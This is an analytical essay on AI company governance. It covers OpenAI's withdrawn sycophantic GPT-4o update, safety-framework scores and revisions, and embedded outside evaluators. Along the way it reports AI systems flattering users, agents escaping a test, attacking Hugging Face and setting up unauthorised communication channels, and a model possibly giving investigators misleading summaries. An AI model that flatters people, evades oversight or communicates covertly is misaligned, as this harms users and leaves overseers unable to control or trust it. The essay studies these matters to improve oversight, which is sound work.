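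*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of researchers who have more leverage than letters alone would give them, because their skills are so scarce that companies have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some of them had criticised. A company spokesperson said that its policy positions are ultimately driven by how fast the technology is advancing. Both sides have a reason to prefer their own account, since researchers like to think they have influence and companies don't want to appear to be run by their staff.

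The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had far less leverage. But these examples concern lobbying and legislation, so they don't show that a researcher can stop a release, and the person who runs the biology tests may not have the bargaining power of a few star researchers. OpenAI also dismissed three employees in early October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the allegations are true, the dismissals may make their former colleagues more reluctant to talk to a researcher or a reporter.

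### What reporters hear

Mills, writing for Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a serious dispute over whether Anthropic and OpenAI could safely release their newest models. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

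Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they were people "familiar with the internal debates", and some were outside the companies. Their impression, which is not a count, was that "many employees" doubted the models could be released safely. The companies could also respond with details that their staff may not be free to discuss. Anthropic's spokesperson said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This is useful evidence if true, but the company chose which delay to mention.

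Fortune's account, published four days later, rests on less evidence. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites five people, three of them former employees, for the claim that Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees, has sometimes found it hard to preserve its focus on safety while expanding. Former staff are better placed to describe how the company used to be than what it is like now. The harshest quotation in the article, that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed", comes from a former OpenAI employee.

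Reporters look for conflict, and people with a grievance seek them out. Contented employees also speak publicly, but they tend to choose other subjects. Drew Bent's reflections after a year at Anthropic, for example, included the observation that its successful products had often begun as side projects, and fond memories of a colleague who used to meet every new recruit. A researcher trying to find out how often release reviews go wrong would also need to hear about reviews in which everyone behaved sensibly, but those would not interest Axios or Bent's followers.

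### Checking one account against another

Agreement among several people is strong evidence only if they learned what they know independently. Hubinger had read Coxon's posts before he endorsed them, so his reply shows that he shares the opinion but isn't independent evidence of the same events. Mills's sources could include ten people who heard about one meeting from the same colleague. Researchers can reduce this problem by interviewing people before they have discussed the events with each other, and by asking each person what they saw themselves, when, and who else was there.

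Dates can show whether two accounts really conflict. The reported numbers of signatories for *Pacing the Frontier* differ, but they are consistent with a list that grew over time. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 1,273 two days later in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Small misquotations matter more. The blog post on Coxon's resignation has Hubinger putting the chance of human extinction at over 10% "this decade", but he wrote "within the next decade", a period that ends about six years later.

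The aftermath of OpenAI's escaped agents is a harder case. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, were pausing some evaluations. Both may be true, but stopping a training run costs a company far more than postponing some tests, so it matters whether OpenAI paused training and for how long.

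A few internal records would settle that question and some of the others:

| Claim | Record that could test it |
|---|---|
| Leike's team struggled to get computing power | Usage logs, compared with OpenAI's promise in July 2023 of a fifth of the computing power it had then secured |
| OpenAI paused training after the escape | Dates on which training runs stopped and restarted |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve security | Planned and actual start dates, and the reasons staff recorded at the time |
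| Researchers changed OpenAI's position on regulation | Drafts from before and after they objected |

The companies hold all of these records. A researcher without the legal power that opened NASA's files to Vaughan can at least ask people to look up their own messages and diaries from a particular week. Doing so is especially useful for studying normalization of deviance, because people who have got used to a warning sign may forget that it ever alarmed them.

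Companies could also help reduce selection bias. Suppose a company let a researcher draw 100 names at random from its staff list and released those people from confidentiality for the interview. If 60 agreed to talk and 30 of them said they had dropped a safety objection under pressure, the true share among the 100 would be between 30% and 70%, whatever the other 40 would have said. That range is still wide, but far narrower than the 9% to 96% that the interviews on automated research allow. Staff would have to believe that the company would never learn who said what, and some at OpenAI might not believe it so soon after the dismissals.

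## Release decisions reconstructed from company documents

AI laboratories mostly publish policies and test results, but occasionally a company explains a decision it regrets. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. The company published two explanations, and reporters later interviewed staff about the events, so researchers without access to the company can follow much of what happened.

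### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates a model by trying many small changes to its training, combining the ones that seem to help, and testing the result. One change in this update was a new reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely than others, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two explanations, each change looked useful by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

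*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The reporters found that engineers had made many candidate versions of an update to ChatGPT, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The version that performed best was one that staff came to call HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. The rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for the product team.

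Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence about HH:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, usefulness and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Trial with a small number of users | People liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
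| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had no sycophancy test even though its published guidelines already told its models to avoid the behaviour. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the hands-on testing, which staff call a "vibe check". One member told the reporters that the team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its test results.

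OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though it had done well in every measured test. OpenAI released the update and a week later called this the wrong decision. NASA's managers had faced a similar choice the night before the Challenger launch.

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

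That version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company didn't want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, though HH itself was in general use for only a few days.

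### Who decided, and what they knew

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's reliance on short-term user feedback and promised better training and more tests. It didn't mention the expert testers or the decision to launch despite their concerns. Anyone who read only that post would have concluded that OpenAI had made a technical mistake nobody noticed. The second post, published within days, changed that account considerably, which is a reason to be careful with any incident where the company has published only one short account.

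Even the longer post doesn't say who made the decision. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics took priority. Turley was overseeing the update but may not have made the final choice. It is also not public how many testers had doubts, whether any asked for a delay, or whether a rival's plans were discussed.

Knowing whether the person who approved the launch had read the Slack channel would be especially useful, because the two cases need different remedies. If they had not read it, this looks like structural secrecy, in which a specific worry about sycophancy became a vague feeling that something was off as it moved up the company. If they had, someone with authority understood the objection and overruled it.

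The testers' track record is also missing. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the testers had felt uneasy about all five and only one had gone badly, their unease would have been almost useless as a warning. If they had felt uneasy only about HH, ignoring them would be much harder to defend. The testers may also have become used to flattery, because GG was already sycophantic and they would naturally have compared HH with it. That would be a small example of the normalization of deviance, but only their notes on earlier versions could confirm it.

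OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try an update early, and announce even small updates along with their known faults. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two found it better at detecting mental health problems. But in October Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Neither fact shows whether testers gained any authority. The best evidence would be a later launch that they delayed even though the numbers looked good, but OpenAI would have to disclose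 it for outsiders to know.

The GPT-4o case is better evidence about how OpenAI handles routine updates than about how it would handle a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The problem in that case was flattery, which is far less serious than a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI wrote that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the dangers it tracks most closely. It has a written safety framework for those dangers.

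### How much the frameworks promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency.

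Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%. Since at least one company has already written each of those provisions, the immaturity of the science can't be the only reason for the low scores.

These scores are for documents, and the researchers note that a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the public test results its framework had promised. The ranking also depends on what the raters look at. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but in another rating that also counted other safety work, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The researchers suggest that companies outside the frontier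 may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

For a study of release decisions, the details about authority are more useful than the total scores. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI scored 90% in the study for having this group, well above any other company. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, under the version of the policy scored in the study, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together.

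So an outsider can learn from a framework who is allowed to overrule whom, which is more than OpenAI's posts reveal about GPT-4o. But the framework doesn't show how often anyone is overruled. An advisory group would get the same score whether the chief executive had always followed its advice or routinely ignored it.

The study also found that nine of the twelve companies made no commitment to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other three committed to very little. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a dedicated effort to do this, but the 2025 version doesn't. This is worrying because even a listed concern can go untested, as sycophancy did.

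### What OpenAI requires of itself

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) looked at a single framework in more detail. OpenAI published this version in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update. Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory, which was developed to explain how objects shape what people do. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action, and for whom.

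They first compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. OpenAI had committed to systematic tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For some other risks, including nuclear weapons and models that escape human control, it planned research but not systematic tests. In their terms, the framework requests some evaluations but does not demand any.

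It lets the chief executive or a delegate appoint the advisory group's members, decide how much money and staff the work gets, and reject the group's recommendations. The strongest kind of prohibition in Coggins and colleagues' scheme is "refused", and they applied it only to attempts by the group to block the leadership. OpenAI had written that the group cannot "filibuster".

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more cautious than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

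Coggins and colleagues' finding that the framework requires nothing is weaker than it sounds, because it rests partly on the point that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no voluntary policy could require anything, even at the most careful company. They also conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, because it dropped that category from the framework. Dropping the category removes a label and perhaps some scrutiny, but "allows" would be fairer than "encourages". Their account of who can overrule whom doesn't depend on either argument and is the most useful part of the paper.

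The law has also changed since they wrote. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. A later change from "will" to "may" in a framework could therefore come from the company's lawyers and have little to do with its safety team.

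### Learning or drift

If a framework is a poor guide to practice at any one moment, its revisions may be more informative. Barkett and colleagues, who think frontier laboratories are prone to the same drift as NASA, suggest using revisions to test whether a company is learning or drifting. A researcher would collect every version of the company's policy, code each change as stricter or looser, and put the changes on a timeline with safety findings and rivals' moves. If the company is learning, revisions should follow new safety information and strengthen or qualify the thresholds that trigger safeguards. If it is drifting, they should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and establish exceptions for competition more firmly.

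Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is well suited to this kind of reconstruction because the company has revised it often and usually says why. The first version, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards Anthropic considered necessary for models of a given ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

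Most of the changes and reasons below come from Anthropic's public log (2026). The log's entry for version 3.0 covers only the new reports and goals. Firstpost reported the end of the pause commitment, and Anthropic gives its reason for ending it in the policy itself. Another reader might code the last column differently.

| Version | Main change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Rushed tests are worse tests | Looser |
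| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | To clarify when stronger safeguards apply | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A security standard excludes more kinds of malicious insider | None in the log | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause regardless of rivals; adds public risk reports and safety goals | One company can't keep the overall risk low | Both |
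| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated AI research | Readers found the wording unclear | Neutral |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside review and approve the reviewers | None in the log | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To fit the threat of concern better | Unclear |

Version 2.0 is already hard to judge by the test. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said that the extra time had made the tests better, and it doubled the interval. The change suggests learning because it followed experience with safety testing, but it also suggests drift because it relaxed a rule that the company had just broken. NASA's engineers likewise relaxed their limits on O-ring damage after studying the damage. In Anthropic's favour,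 it published the lapse along with less flattering ones, such as running tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

### The end of the pause commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the most important revision, came in February 2026 and separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it has promised to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

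Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps this structure and attributes it to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

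This fits the prediction for drift quite well. Anthropic had previously reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and competition now shapes the whole policy. But the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not responding to any particular move by a rival.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. The timing fits both a sympathetic reading, that Anthropic had learned its thresholds were hard to apply, and a suspicious one, that it rewrote the rules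 because they were about to become demanding.

People who follow the company closely disagree too. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Both views can be right, because Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the promise, but people who had relied on the promise still lost it.

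A third possibility, besides learning and drift, is that Anthropic knowingly accepted more risk because it thought the alternative was worse. It dropped its best-known commitment in a single day and published a long argument for the change, so this would not be gradual drift. If the change was a mistake, it was a strategic one, and teaching staff to notice drift wouldn't have prevented it.

### How much a few revisions can show

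Of the seven revisions in the table, two loosened the policy, two tightened it, and three were mixed, neutral or unclear, so a count does not show whether the policy became looser or stricter overall. A count would also give the loss of the pause commitment the same weight as an amended footnote.

Dates are no better as evidence, because so much happens in this industry. If rivals made two notable moves a month, at random times, about 86% of 30-day periods would contain at least one. Most revisions would therefore appear to follow a competitor's move, even if nobody at the company was watching competitors. Safety findings are also frequent. A researcher would have to decide which events count before looking at the revisions, because it would be too easy to find a suitable one afterwards.

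Changes across several companies look somewhat more like drift than Anthropic's history does by itself. SaferAI researchers compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that oversee its decisions and added a provision that lets it weigh risk relative to what competitors have already released. OpenAI and Meta also measure some risks against what others have done. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a clear justification for its changes, whereas Anthropic did for version 3.0.

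But the companies aren't independent cases. They borrow from one another's frameworks, and once several define acceptable risk by comparison with competitors, one company lowering its standard can lead the others to lower theirs. Some of the vaguer wording may also reflect legal caution rather than a change in what staff do.

The test would be better if coders saw the altered passages without dates or company names, so that their opinion of Anthropic or xAI couldn't affect the coding. The drafts and comments behind each revision would be even more useful. They would support Anthropic's explanation if they showed that staff proposed the six-month interval in the week after a rushed round of tests, but not if the proposal first appeared in a plan for releasing models faster.

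### A comparison of four companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) also asks whether competition weakens oversight, but uses a much wider range of documents. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their policies, executives' statements, press investigations and academic work. Frimpong defines ethics suppression as a situation in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. This is close to what Ali and colleagues called decoupling, but puts more emphasis on how reviewers lose influence as competition grows.

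Frimpong coded the documents for what ethics structures a company had, what authority those structures held, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what happened to the reviewers' influence. All four companies had visible ethics structures, but Frimpong judged that they had less authority than their visibility suggested. At Google, responsibility was spread over so many departments that disputes were hard to resolve. At Meta, reviewers tended to respond to problems after a release. At OpenAI, the urgency to deploy left less room for caution or dissent.

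Frimpong admits the main weaknesses. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second person would have coded the documents the same way. The study used no interviews or internal records, so it can't show what happened in any particular meeting. Ali and colleagues, who talked to ethics staff, had much better evidence that reviewers lacked authority.

The choice of companies is a more serious problem. Frimpong selected only firms that faced strong competition and had already had a public dispute over ethics or governance. Finding both in all four cases can't show that one causes the other, because the selection left out any company that had fierce competitors but avoided a public dispute, perhaps because its reviewers were influential. Frimpong found little visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the case as evidence that mature oversight comes under strain. If public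 conflict and its absence both support the theory, it is hard to see what result would have counted against it. A stronger study would include a company whose reviewers had delayed an important product while its rivals were moving fast.

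## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders work in their offices, where they could see some of what published documents leave out. In these reviews, called embedded assessments, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two and proposes how companies should run later ones. The evaluators were technical specialists, but they also did some things a social researcher would want to do, such as questioning staff and reading internal records.

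### The first two visits

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that watches the company's own AI agents for harmful behaviour. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. It described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider would probably have missed it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix them, and a second visit was only tentatively planned.

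The findings appeared in a wider METR report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also used the companies' answers to a questionnaire about their internal use of AI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

The second assessment, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August.

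The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have seen fewer than a quarter of these transcripts. They revised their report substantially after each return visit.

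METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how well the company was investigating itself. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

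METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because there was far too much material for three people to read. One of the models that helped with the analysis had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that this model had given misleading summaries.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the scope and terms. According to METR, the report discloses every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In a footnote, the investigators say that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting in outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions but admit that this affected their "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, so the report's facts are probably more trustworthy than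 its tone.

According to another footnote, several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May, two months before the attack. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes a similar remark that Time magazine attributed to an employee: "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

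Anyone studying normalization of deviance would want to know who noticed the behaviour in May, what they called it, and whether anyone suggested stopping the tests. Staff may have got used to it, or been alarmed and working on a fix. None of the seven questions would have settled this. The senator's letter also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what the investigators could see.

### Promises and pilots since September

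In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised a review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates this pledge to 12 September.

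Evaluators quickly set out their terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no reward that depends on what they find. It also asks companies to host several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.

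On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so its independence depends partly on how much of that work involves Anthropic's products. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by 15 October a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and was due to publish its risk assessments.

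OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

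These are serious projects, but they aren't what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good partners when nobody was forcing it to, but agrees that the pilot falls short. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different promise, made under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

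Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and it may already have needed to use it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. The report is brief and comes from a minor outlet. Apollo had described its access as "scoped" from the start, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI reduced that access or the report refers to limits Apollo had already accepted.

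### A design for longer stays

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, want evaluators to test the company's systems directly, talk to its staff and read its internal records. Combining these sources lets evaluators check, for example, whether the people who run a monitoring system agree with the official document about how well it works. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request.

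One recommendation is that evaluators stay continuously. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but the deadline discourages evaluators from investigating unexpected findings, and the company's systems keep changing after they leave. A company that chooses the dates may also invite evaluators when it expects good results, and one that knows the date in advance can make things look better beforehand. Inspectors in some industries arrive unannounced for this reason, but an AI company might need time to arrange security for the visit.

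Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could correct errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings while still disclosing that the review took place. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they would probably block the reviews the public most needed to read. Charnock and colleagues favour a guarantee that companies can't block publication.

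A named senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency. The company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report its progress.

These steps partly address a concern in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. The steps would give evaluators a way to reach the board, which most of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues lacked, but would not give them the power to stop anything.

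### What social researchers could study

Much of this design is organisational research. Evaluators could interview staff, write questionnaires, attend meetings, read internal messaging channels and inspect board minutes. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can learn from meetings how people make deployment and incident decisions, and whether this differs from the written process, which makes attending them a direct way to look for decoupling. They also suggest asking alignment researchers whether current methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. A researcher who repeated those interviews could see whether staff grew more confident without new evidence, as the weapons designers Gusterson studied did when their confidence in tests spread to deterrence.

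Technical evaluators have their own reasons to want this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. Staff read about 50 of these, after software has filtered and summarised them.

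Warnings could be lost along the way, as they were in NASA's launch reviews. An observer could find out whether the people who read those 50 records trust the summaries, and what they do when one looks alarming. METR's public account of its first visit doesn't mention assessing how flagged behaviour reaches reviewers.

As a minimum, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. That includes some questions about how people work, but few about how leaders decide:

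| Question | In the recommended minimum? |
|---|---|
| Do warnings about AI agents reach a person in time? | Yes |
| Do staff follow the company's rules for restricting agents? | Yes |
| How does the company decide that a model is safe for internal use? | Partly, through its records |
| Why did leaders approve a public release against advice? | No |
| Did a reviewer drop an objection, and why? | No |
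| Did a rival's launch affect the date? | No |

The omissions are understandable, because the paper concentrates on risks from companies' internal use of AI and calls for later assessments to go further. Anthropic has described a broader role in which evaluators can follow its decisions about how to build and deploy models. If METR's team can do that in practice, it might be able to answer some of the last three questions. Pistillo and colleagues report that people, usually senior ones, still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, so evaluators could still observe human decision-making.

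The security rules would cause more problems for a sociologist than for an engineer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could log evaluators' activity, stop them taking copies away, and have lawyers review their notes. A sociologist's field notes record who said what, while an engineer's notes are mostly about software. If the company's lawyers read that someone had dropped a safety objection under pressure, they might work out who it was even without a name. Courts can also force evaluators to hand over records, so a researcher who promised staff confidentiality might be unable to keep the promise. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

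The sociologists who studied weapons laboratories avoided some of these problems by working without security clearance and staying away from secrets. Researchers studying AI laboratories could do the same, but they would miss internal meetings. Joining an existing evaluation team is probably the easiest way to get access. An interviewer on METR's team at OpenAI could have asked the nine researchers when they first noticed the agents' behaviour and whom they told, but only if OpenAI had agreed to add this to the seven existing questions.

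### Evaluation on the company's terms

A more basic objection is that companies decide which evaluators to let in, what they examine and what they can publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper on licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements, argues that embedding evaluators could make such control by companies seem normal. It notes that developers have already limited evaluators' access and given them very little time, and that disputes over publishing threaten the independence of the new assessments.

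This criticism partly applies to METR's investigation at OpenAI. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the questions, and OpenAI selected the first transcripts and controlled the redactions. But OpenAI supplied much more data when asked, and METR was free to list what it hadn't been allowed to investigate.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators may share the blind spots of the companies' staff, because many come from the same professional and social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. They want evaluation teams to include people who can conduct interviews and who know the settings where AI is used. This is a good argument for adding social researchers, provided they don't all come from the same circles too.

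Their third complaint is that the emerging system serves frontier companies and focuses on catastrophe, while the businesses and public bodies that use AI need evidence about everyday failures. This is a reasonable argument for doing other evaluations as well, but it gives no reason to think embedded ones do little about catastrophic risk. All four writers have ties to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they may stand to gain from a broader market for it.

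Their main safeguard is to have bodies outside the company settle disputes. A separate body would license evaluators and check that their requests were proportionate to the risk. The evaluators would record their plan before they began. If the company refused to provide something, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the company disputed a finding, the finding would go to a panel that was paid from a separate fund and had played no part in the original evaluation. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result, so a company couldn't get a better result by hiding information. Evaluators could adopt this last rule now, but most of the institutions that the other rules depend on don't exist yet.

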